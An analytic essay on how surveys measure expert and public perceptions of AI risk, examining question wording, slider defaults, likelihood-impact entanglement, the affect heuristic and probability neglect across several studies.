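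The results for misuse and existential risk have a further complication, because misuse leaves more room for disagreement about impact. The death toll is part of what human extinction means, so two people who disagree about that risk will disagree almost entirely about its likelihood, as A and B did once they added "with mass deaths" to their description of a grid shutdown. A terrorist attack with AI weapons could kill five people or five million, so people who imagine different attacks will give different impact ratings.

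This might be enough to produce the pattern in the survey, even if voters and experts disagreed about the same thing in both cases. If voters think AI would make attackers and accidents far more destructive, they would give misuse a higher impact, because each attack would do more harm. They would also give extinction a higher likelihood, because more destruction makes it more likely that nobody survives. Researchers who followed the rule would then study the effects of misuse and the causes of extinction, even though both groups need to know how far the damage could spread.

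### What the impact questions measured

Even the conclusion that the groups differed more about impact assumes that people imagined the event had happened when they answered the impact question, and the question's wording makes this doubtful.

Several of the impact questions were broader than the matching likelihood questions. For one economic risk, respondents judged the likelihood of a global financial meltdown but the impact of "financial problems". Someone still thinking of a meltdown would choose a high number, while someone who took the words literally might think of a bad year for the stock market and choose a low one. If voters tended to think of a meltdown and experts tended to take the words literally, their impact ratings would differ even if they agreed about how bad a meltdown would be.

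The questions also asked what the impact "might be", which people can take in at least two ways. Some will describe the worst case, since almost anything might happen, and others will describe what they expect on average. The emergency planner who expected a blackout to kill 500 people on average also gave a 10% chance to 4,550 deaths, so he could have answered with either number.

A more serious problem is that "might be" doesn't stop people from counting their doubts about the event twice. Suppose an expert and a voter agree that a meltdown would deserve an impact rating of 80, but the expert thinks it has a 20% chance of happening and the voter thinks 30%. If both scale down their impact ratings by these probabilities, the expert will answer 16 and the voter 24, and they will seem to disagree about impact when they don't. Multiplying likelihood by impact then counts likelihood twice, so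 the voter's expected harm comes out as 2.25 times the expert's when it should be 1.5 times.

Voters gave higher likelihoods than experts, so if people in both groups discounted impact in this way, some of the gap in likelihood would have carried over into the impact ratings. The coefficient of 0.649 would then be too high as a measure of disagreement about impact alone. General dread may also have raised the voters' ratings more than the experts'. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites earlier research in which the public was more prone than experts to a generalised dread of unfamiliar technological threats.

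The sliders started at zero, which may have lowered the ratings a little. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. People who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked a button. When asked how bossy they were on a scale from 1 to 8, for example, those using sliders averaged 3.77 and those using buttons 4.02, a difference of about 4% of the scale's length. Moving the starting point to the right-hand end shifted the answers to the right.

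A slider's starting position can also attract answers directly. *Where Should I Start?*, which reports four experiments on web surveys, found that on 101-point scales, significantly more people chose 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that value. It found no consistent effect on 7- or 21-point scales. Zero wasn't among the values it listed, but a zero is harder to interpret than most answers because the respondent may think a risk is impossible or may never have touched the slider.

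The sliders started at zero, but this probably explains little of the gap between experts and voters. Both groups used the same sliders, so a pull towards zero should have lowered both groups' ratings. The pull could have widened the gap if experts were more likely than voters to leave a slider at zero, or narrowed it if voters were more likely to do so.

The ratings for extinction are a way to check whether people assumed that the event had happened. Nothing on the list could kill more people than extinction, so anyone who judges impact by deaths should put it at the top of the scale, however unlikely they think it is. Ratings well below the top would suggest that people marked it down because they doubted it would happen.

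Dreksler and colleagues, who took their numbers from the paper's figures, list extinction last among the four risks that voters rated highest for impact. They don't say whether the list is in order. If it is, voters on average rated the impact of terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction above that of the death of everyone on Earth. Very few people can believe that the terrorist attack would be worse. More likely, voters found it more plausible and let this affect their rating of its impact. A few may also have taken impact to mean something else, such as how much an event would change their own lives, or may have thought that human extinction wouldn't be so bad.

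## How the gap between experts and the public depends on the question

When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about 18 possible harms from AI, voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. Surveys that ask about other things can find a different gap, or the opposite one. In one recent study, experts thought most AI developments were more likely than the public did, but less risky. In another, experts' estimate of the probability of an AI disaster was almost twice the public's.

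### More likely but less risky

Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years, from "carries out medical diagnoses" to "destroys humanity". The figures below come from the preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. The journal version is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

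Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 and rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The researchers converted the answers from six-point scales to a scale from −100 to +100. The last column of the table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations of people's average ratings, calculated from the preprint's test statistics.

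| | Experts | Public | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | 0.42 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | 0.50 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | 0.64 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | 0.45 |

The two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If people's average ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert would give higher likelihoods than a randomly chosen member of the public about 62% of the time, and lower risks about 64% of the time. Brauner and colleagues call the effects generally small and suggest that the variety of topics weakened them.

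The expert group was also broad. The survey team contacted about 450 AI researchers, mostly through their own networks and lists of recent authors. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 62 described themselves as well informed or as having only basic knowledge, and 77 came from Germany. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so translation could explain some of the gap.

Experts expected more from AI than the public did, but felt less at risk from it. These views are compatible because many of the 71 developments are capabilities, which can arrive without causing harm. Harm also requires that somebody uses the system, that it fails or is misused, and that safeguards don't catch the problem. An expert can be sure that a capability will arrive and still doubt that each of these later steps will happen.

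For some capabilities, believing that the technology works well raises people's likelihood ratings and lowers their risk ratings. Experts were more confident than the public that AI would fly airplanes by itself, from take-off to landing, and they also thought this was much less risky. Somebody who believes the technology works well will expect airlines to adopt it and flights to be safe.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Risk (experts) | Risk (public) |
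|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomously takes off, flies, and lands airplanes | 44.9 | 25.2 | −13.0 | 37.0 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79.0 | 47.0 | 4.9 | 20.9 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

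On average, experts rated the developments as more likely but less risky than the public did, but this pattern holds for only 37 of the 71. Experts rated another 13 higher than the public did on both likelihood and risk, including criminal misuse, favouritism towards certain groups, AI that determines warfare and AI that writes the news by itself. For 17 developments, including loss of control, loneliness and the destruction of humanity, the public gave higher ratings on both, as voters did in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. For the remaining four, the public gave the higher likelihood ratings and experts the higher risk ratings.

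These counts are rough because only about 25 experts rated each development. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 50 points, their average would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 56-point gap in the rated likelihood of AI destroying humanity is far too large for that.

The overall averages therefore depend on which developments the researchers put on the list. They chose the 71 developments through expert workshops and earlier research, making sure to cover the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. A list with more lost-control scenarios and fewer medical ones could have made the public appear to expect more from AI than the experts do. The two groups still ranked the developments in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 for likelihood.

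The wording of the risk question also matters. People rated the risk of each development "for yourself personally" and were not told to assume that it would happen. On average, experts rated the personal risk of AI destroying humanity at 31, far below that of AI knowing everything about them, at 74. Extinction would presumably be worse for them than losing their privacy, so they probably gave it a lower rating because they thought it very unlikely.

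For the question about overall value, respondents did have to assume that the development had happened. Experts then rated the destruction of humanity worse (−81) than AI knowing everything about them (−63), as one would expect. The gap between experts and the public also reversed. The public had rated the destruction of humanity as riskier than experts did, but when both groups had to assume it, the public rated it less negatively than experts did, at −43 on average.

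That −43 is hard to take as a considered opinion, given that the public rated misuse by criminals at −66. Members of the public gave five ratings for each of 15 developments in about ten minutes, which left less than eight seconds per answer. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than careful thought. There is also no sign that experts discounted unlikely risks throughout the survey, since their average ratings of likelihood and risk were almost uncorrelated across the 71 developments (r = 0.04).

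### A small disaster and a global one

The public sometimes thinks a harm is less likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters gave probabilities for several kinds of AI disaster. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

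One of the events was an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public gave it only 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave such an incident, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035.

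The threshold for deaths is low enough that a single plane crash could meet it. The definition's two thresholds are also very unequal, since 50 deaths would match $100 billion only if each death counted as $2 billion. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast that something will go badly wrong at least once in about 25 years, and doesn't show how much total harm experts expect.

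In the German study, experts rated fairly ordinary harms, such as criminal misuse, as more likely than the public did, and rated AI escaping control or destroying humanity as less likely. An infrastructure failure that kills 50 people is also a fairly ordinary harm, which may explain why the public gave it a lower likelihood than experts did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave higher likelihood ratings than experts across all 18 harms taken together.

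The long period could be another reason. A constant risk of about 4% a year adds up to roughly 62% by the end of 2050, and one of about 1.7% a year adds up to 35%. Someone who thinks of a disaster as rare and doesn't work out how the risk accumulates will give too low an answer. Superforecasters practise this sort of arithmetic, and their median was even higher than the experts', although their skill is in forecasting rather than in AI. This suggests that the public's lower figure has as much to do with how people handle such questions as with what they know about AI. The surveys also took place almost three years apart, with different experts, and it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

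The panel also considered a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within five years. Forecasters gave one set of probabilities for slow AI progress by 2030, where AI remains a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

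| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the experts' median probability of the larger catastrophe for 2050 is only about a twelfth of the 62% for the smaller event. The same experts can therefore look alarmed or fairly calm depending on which result a journalist reports. The Forecasting Research Institute published medians for the larger catastrophe only for experts, so it is unclear whether the public would give it a higher probability. The German results on the destruction of humanity suggest the public might.

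The table also shows how a disagreement about the pace of AI can lead to one about catastrophe. Suppose two experts both accept the 2050 medians of 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress, but one thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance and the other thinks 20%. (These two chances are invented, and slow progress is the only alternative.) The first expert's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, more than twice the second's 1.8%. Discussing pandemics or power grids wouldn't narrow this gap, because the experts only disagree about how fast AI will improve.

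In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules. The death toll is part of the event's definition, so this disagreement about what happens after things start to go wrong appears as a difference in likelihood.

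Forecasters also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, so AI can be compared with other dangers. With rapid progress, the experts' median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each respondent and found a median of 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some of the variation came from disagreement about what counts as AI-related. For example, two people could expect the same pandemic but disagree about whether to attribute it to AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share treated the other causes as separate.

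One of the panel's questions asked how much money would be lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2031. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025. The median expert predicted $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. A forecast like this shows how much harm people expect, which a yes-or-no question with a low threshold can't do.

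### Why the Delphi study's figures are so much higher

The chances of catastrophe look far higher in the study of 272 experts led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels of harm. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

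The table gives the average probability of catastrophe within five years for four of the 24 risks, first with no new measures against AI risks and then with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

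With mitigations, environmental harm stayed at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Misalignment, where AI pursues unintended goals, fell eight points to 9%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

It's unclear how the experts thought the mitigations would work. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks could mean that they expected fewer attacks, or as many attacks with fewer deaths in each. We can't tell which, because they gave no separate probability for an attack. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

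An average of 21.5% within five years, for one risk out of 24, is far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% to 1% by 2030 for all AI-related catastrophes together. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths, and the institute's threshold is about 800 times as high. If each tenfold increase in the death toll divided a disaster's probability by three (an invented rate), an 800-fold increase would divide it by about 24, turning 21.5% into 0.9%.

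A risk could also reach the top level without killing anybody, by causing more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The institute asked about democracy in a separate question. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. An expert who expected this could consistently give a high probability of catastrophe in the Delphi study and a very low one in the institute's survey.

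The financial threshold of $100 billion may be easier to reach than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If the median expert forecast in the institute's survey for cybercrime under slow AI progress is right, losses reported to the FBI from 2026 to 2030 would total roughly $170 billion. Someone who counted losses over all five years and attributed about three fifths of them to AI would consider that a catastrophe, while someone who pictured a single event costing $100 billion would not.

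Other features of the study could also have raised its figures:

- **Averages.** The Delphi figures are means, while the institute reports medians. If eight out of ten experts say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20% but the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes, which is when the two kinds of average differ most.
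- **The answer format.** With five levels to fill, an expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe.
- **The choice of experts.** People who specialise in AI risk, and who rated only the risks in their own field, may be more worried than others. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

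The data don't show how much each of these mattered. Saeri and colleagues consider the figures consistent with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They also warn against reading the 18 risks above 10% as 18 separate chances of disaster, since one catastrophe could count under several risks and nobody estimated the chance that at least one would happen.

Summaries of the study can omit these qualifications. MIT's web page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, but the paper describes its figures as summaries of what experts believe, which shouldn't be read as real-world frequencies. The page also says that most frameworks for managing risk would treat such a probability as intolerable. That depends on what counts as a catastrophe, because a regulator who would reject a 10% chance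 of a million deaths might accept a 10% chance of the world economy losing $100 billion in five years.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the results with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. The experts gave only one set of points for each risk and scenario, so both axes appear to summarise the same answers, even though the chart looks like a risk matrix. Risks high on one axis will tend to be high on the other, whatever the experts thought about the chance of the underlying event.

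### What worry leaves out

Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose from all 24 risks the three they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. These choices only partly matched the severity ratings.

| | Five highest in average severity | Five most often chosen as a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
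| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The first three in the severity column all averaged 3.49 out of 5, so their order means nothing. The largest mismatch the paper points out is for overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth in severity.

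Experts' severity ratings and choices of concern may differ partly because different people answered the two questions about each risk. Experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a concern, so many chose risks they knew less about. They may also have cared about harms that the severity scale measured badly, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

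How the list divides the risks probably mattered too. Three of the 24 risks are about false information: AI that spreads it by accident, people who use AI to spread it on purpose, and a public that no longer shares a common picture of reality. An expert worried about this whole area had to use all three choices to cover it. If the researchers had merged the three, the combined risk might well have come first. No risk was a top concern for more than 27% of the experts, while random choices would have given each one 12.5%.

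Concern was a poor guide to expected severity even among specialists, who had spent three rounds thinking about levels of harm. There is little reason to expect a better match in an ordinary opinion poll, where people give a single answer about how worried they are. Someone who says they are "very concerned" about AI weapons may only mean that governments aren't doing enough.

Answers to broad questions about attitudes reflect even more factors. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the two groups as "far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions for AI". A lack of enthusiasm could come from expecting more harm or less benefit. In the German study, the gap between the groups was larger for benefit than for risk. If the same is true in the United States, evidence that AI is useful to people might do more to close the gap in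 enthusiasm than evidence that it is safer than they think.

People can also agree about the risks and benefits and still weigh them differently. Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall opinion of AI. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public. They conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does. But when they compared the 71 developments instead of the individual respondents, risk had nearly the same weight in both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), which makes that conclusion less certain.

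Surveys that cover only extinction have a different weakness. Respondents all judge the likelihood of the same harm, but the surveys miss every smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. One person who gives that answer might expect AI to be almost harmless otherwise, while another might expect several disasters that kill millions. They would want very different policies, but the survey would record them as agreeing.

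The answer scale matters most for events this unlikely. If the German study's likelihood scale measured probability, with −100 meaning 0% and +100 meaning 100%, the public would on average have given a 40% chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years, and experts 12%. The institute's median expert gave less than half that 12% chance to a catastrophe that most people survive, even assuming rapid progress and allowing until 2050.

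Probably few of the German study's experts meant a chance near 12%. The lowest of the six options stood for "will not happen", and the next was already a fifth of the way along the scale. An expert who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose between them. If 60% of the experts had chosen the second option and the rest the lowest, their average would have been −76, which is what the study found. The public clearly thought the destruction of humanity more likely than experts did, but the scale was too coarse to show whether they thought it three times as likely or three hundred times.

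## Why ratings of likelihood and impact affect each other

Even when a survey asks about likelihood and impact separately, the answers can depend on each other. People may rate an event's impact lower because they doubt it will happen, as the experts in the German study apparently did when they rated their personal risk from the destruction of humanity. They may also rate an event as likelier because it would be terrible, or give both higher ratings because they dislike the technology in general. Psychologists have tested several of these effects, but the experiments described below used hazards such as nuclear power, arsenic and poisoned apples, so they show what can happen but not how large the effects are for AI.

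### Importance that already includes probability

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) analyses other questions from the 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated 15 global risks. Each person also considered five of 13 problems that AI might cause. They estimated the chance that each problem would affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

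One problem, "value alignment", was that AI systems might unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. Another, "critical AI systems failure", was that accidents in military systems or infrastructure might kill at least 10% of humanity. The table gives the average answers for these and two other problems, from figures published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

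| | Chance of affecting many Americans | Importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 |

Of 13 issues, respondents rated failures that could kill a tenth of humanity as the least important to manage, slightly below ordinary misalignment. Zhang and Dafoe read this as a "probability-weighted assessment of importance", because such a failure would presumably matter far more than misalignment if it happened. They recommend assuming that respondents generally gave less weight to improbable risks when rating importance.

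The likelihood answers don't fully support this reading. Weighting by 55% instead of 60% would offset only about a 9% difference in severity, and hundreds of millions of deaths are surely more than 9% worse than the harms in the alignment question. Respondents also gave autonomous weapons a likelihood of 55% but rated them among the most important problems to manage.

Zhang and Dafoe could still be right, because they asked how likely the problem was to "impact large numbers of people", not how likely it was to kill a tenth of humanity. A respondent might think that failing hospital networks will probably affect many people, but that 800 million deaths are almost impossible. If she was thinking of those deaths when she rated importance, she was weighting them by a probability that the survey didn't measure.

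The gap is also small. About 770 people rated each problem, so if their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75, the margin of error for the difference between two averages would be roughly 0.08, the same size as the gap. All 13 averages were between 2.47 and 2.62, which suggests that many people chose the top option and so could not show that one problem was much worse than another.

Ratings of importance varied more with people's age than with the problem they were rating. About 85% of Americans over 73 called each problem very important to manage, compared with 40% of those under 38. Older people were also less supportive of developing AI. They may have had specific reasons for worrying about each of the 13 problems, but they may simply have felt worse about AI as a whole.

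### One feeling behind several answers

Psychologists call the good or bad feeling that something arouses *affect*. People who rely on the affect heuristic consult this feeling instead of answering each question separately. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used this heuristic to explain why people who consider a technology risky also tend to see few benefits in it. In reality, high risks and high benefits probably tend to go together, because society seldom tolerates things that are both dangerous and useless.

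In one experiment, just over 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated it again. Each text covered either risks or benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not cover benefits.

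Many students didn't react this way. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Finucane and colleagues also asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 hazards, giving some unlimited time and others about five seconds per rating. The correlation across students between a hazard's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. This suggests that people rely more on their feelings when they have to hurry. Members of the public in the German study of AI had less than eight seconds per answer.

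*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication of the experiment with the short texts, reports two studies with enough participants to detect the effect reliably. Both found a strong negative relationship between judgements of risk and benefit.

These studies didn't measure likelihood and impact separately, so applying their findings to surveys that did requires a further assumption. If dread of a technology lowers people's ratings of its benefits, it presumably raises their ratings of both the likelihood and the impact of its harms. A single difference in feeling between voters and experts would then look like two disagreements. Suppose a voter who dreads AI rates a cyberattack as twice as likely and twice as harmful as an expert does. The logarithmic method would attribute half of the gap to likelihood and half to impact. But if dread caused both differences, evidence about attackers or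 blackouts might change neither rating.

It is hard to tell from published averages whether this happens. For the 15 global risks in the 2018 survey, average likelihood and average impact correlate at about 0.4, so risks that people rated as likelier also tended to be rated as somewhat more harmful. People's feelings about a risk could explain this by influencing both ratings. But the correlation could also be due to chance, since there are only 15 risks, or to some dangers really being both common and harmful. Researchers would need to check whether people who give a risk a higher likelihood rating than average also give it a higher impact rating than average.

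### Do severe events seem more likely?

People might also think an event more likely because it would be so bad. This is hard to test with real events, because the worst ones tend to be rare and some people know more about them than others. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided these problems by showing all participants the correct probability in a picture.

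In one experiment, participants looked at a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, too many to count quickly. Each cell represented a tree in an orchard, and trees of one colour bore bad apples. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's young daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they only tasted sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, about half or more than 90% of the orchard.

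Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. Harris and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment, and again when they changed the colours and proportions. The test statistics imply a difference of only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

Harris and colleagues think people give higher estimates for severe events because underestimating the danger has worse consequences than overestimating it, not simply because severe events seem more likely. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, whereas if he overestimates it, he will worry more than he needs to. People therefore give a high number to be safe, but this only makes sense if somebody can still act on the estimate.

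To test the explanation, they told new participants that the bad apples were poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer had no way left to protect his daughter. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and had asked for their estimate. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although the difference disappeared for the grid with the most bad trees.

An experiment about debris from military training flights gave weaker support. As predicted, estimates were highest when the debris might hit a town and the air force was still considering the site. But the statistical test of whether severity mattered more when someone could still act was not significant.

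An expert who expects a government to use her answers is in a similar position to the people who advised the farmer. She might believe a catastrophe has a 7% chance and report 10% to be safe. Anyone who multiplies her answer by the impact will then count some of the impact twice. For very rare events, even a small upward adjustment could make the estimate several times larger. The orchard experiments can't show whether this happens, because participants answered in steps of five percentage points.

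### When vivid harm crowds out the odds

People can also judge a probability correctly and then ignore it. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to its probability. They may accept that a disaster is very unlikely and still demand as much protection as if it were fairly likely.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, relies heavily on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock that would be painful but not dangerous. The table gives the median answers.

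| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability was 99 times as high, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. On average, students who faced the higher risk would pay 173% more when the description was plain ($194 instead of $71) and 81% more when it was gruesome ($241 instead of $133). This fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

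Even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk, so emotion can't be the only cause. Sunstein also cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and most people can't judge such a small number without something to compare it with.

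The evidence on emotion is less secure than the table suggests. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, which used attractive outcomes instead of shocks. FORRT's replication database lists this attempt as failed in its entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, with a very small effect in the opposite direction to the prediction (d = −0.08). The result for shocks may still be correct, but it needs its own replication.

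If Sunstein is right, questions about worry or priority will be affected more than questions about likelihood. He describes a study in which the odds of losing money influenced how much people would pay for an investment but had little effect on how worried they felt. A voter could likewise give an AI disaster a 2% chance, agree with experts about the damage, and still give it the priority she would give a 20% chance. Her ratings of likelihood and impact would not explain why she and the experts disagree. She might also expect too much from safety measures. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it.

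### Error or a richer idea of harm?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that laypeople judge a risk by how much they dread it, how unfamiliar it is and how little control they have over it, as well as by how many people it may kill. Many imagined AI disasters have all of these features. A voter who calls AI riskier than road traffic may therefore agree with an expert about the expected number of deaths but mean something broader by "risk".

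Slovic concluded that experts and the public should each respect the other's insights. He helped write the study of the affect heuristic, so he doesn't deny that feelings can mislead people. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes two basic ways of understanding risk. Only one of them, the "analytic system", applies rules such as probability theory.

Sunstein agrees with Slovic that people can reasonably care about whether a death involves special suffering, or whether a danger falls mainly on the poor. But he doubts that such values explain most disagreements between experts and the public. He thinks that experts often know facts that other people don't, and that probability neglect is a large part of why the public worries more than experts about shark attacks, nuclear power and terrorism.

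Sunstein's argument is more convincing for shark attacks than for AI, because experts can count shark attacks, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. He allows that when people can't assign probabilities, they might do well to focus on the worst case. That exception could cover a voter who worries about losing control of AI, but probably not one who worries about AI-assisted fraud, which leaves plenty of records.

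Dread can reasonably raise someone's rating of impact. They may think a death caused by an uncontrollable machine is worse than a death on the road, which a scale that only counts deaths won't capture. But dread is no reason to rate the machine as more likely to kill. Lack of control can legitimately raise both ratings, because if nobody can switch a system off, an accident is more likely and will probably do more damage before it ends.

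To find out what they disagree about, an expert and a voter could agree on a probability and a number of deaths, then each say how many road deaths would be as bad as one death caused by AI. If the voter says three and the expert says one, they differ on values, and more evidence about AI is unlikely to change that. If the voter also says one but still wants far more spending on AI risk, she may be ignoring the probability, or may think the spending would be more effective than the expert does.

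### What better questions would cost

Researchers could ask half of their respondents about likelihood and the other half about impact, so that nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Dread could still raise both groups' ratings, and each question would get half as many answers. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues had split their 118 experts this way, the margins of error would have been about 40% wider. They also could not have calculated any individual's expected harm, or told whether a particular expert differed from the others on likelihood or on impact.

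Asking everyone both questions at different times is cheaper, but it may not stop one answer from affecting the other. The Australian students rated all 23 hazards on one scale before they saw the other, with the hazards in a different order each time. Their risk and benefit ratings were still related, especially under time pressure.

Another remedy is to tell people to assume that the event has happened. A survey could ask, "An attack has shut down the grid. How many people die in the following year?" This leaves less room for doubts about the attack than asking what its impact "might be", as the 2024 survey did. But people then have to picture a disaster they may consider absurd, and picturing it may frighten them. Sunstein cites research in which people became more concerned about an unlikely risk after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. Asking about likelihood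 first keeps this from affecting the likelihood answer, although that answer may then influence the impact answer.

Concrete thresholds, such as "at least one million deaths", make clear what people are rating. They need to be in the question itself, since respondents can otherwise overlook them or answer about something milder. The 2018 survey described in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents' average likelihoods implied that about eight of the 15 global risks would happen within ten years. GovAI suggests that people may have taken "significant" harm to mean something fairly minor, or may have chosen answers around the middle option of 40–60%.

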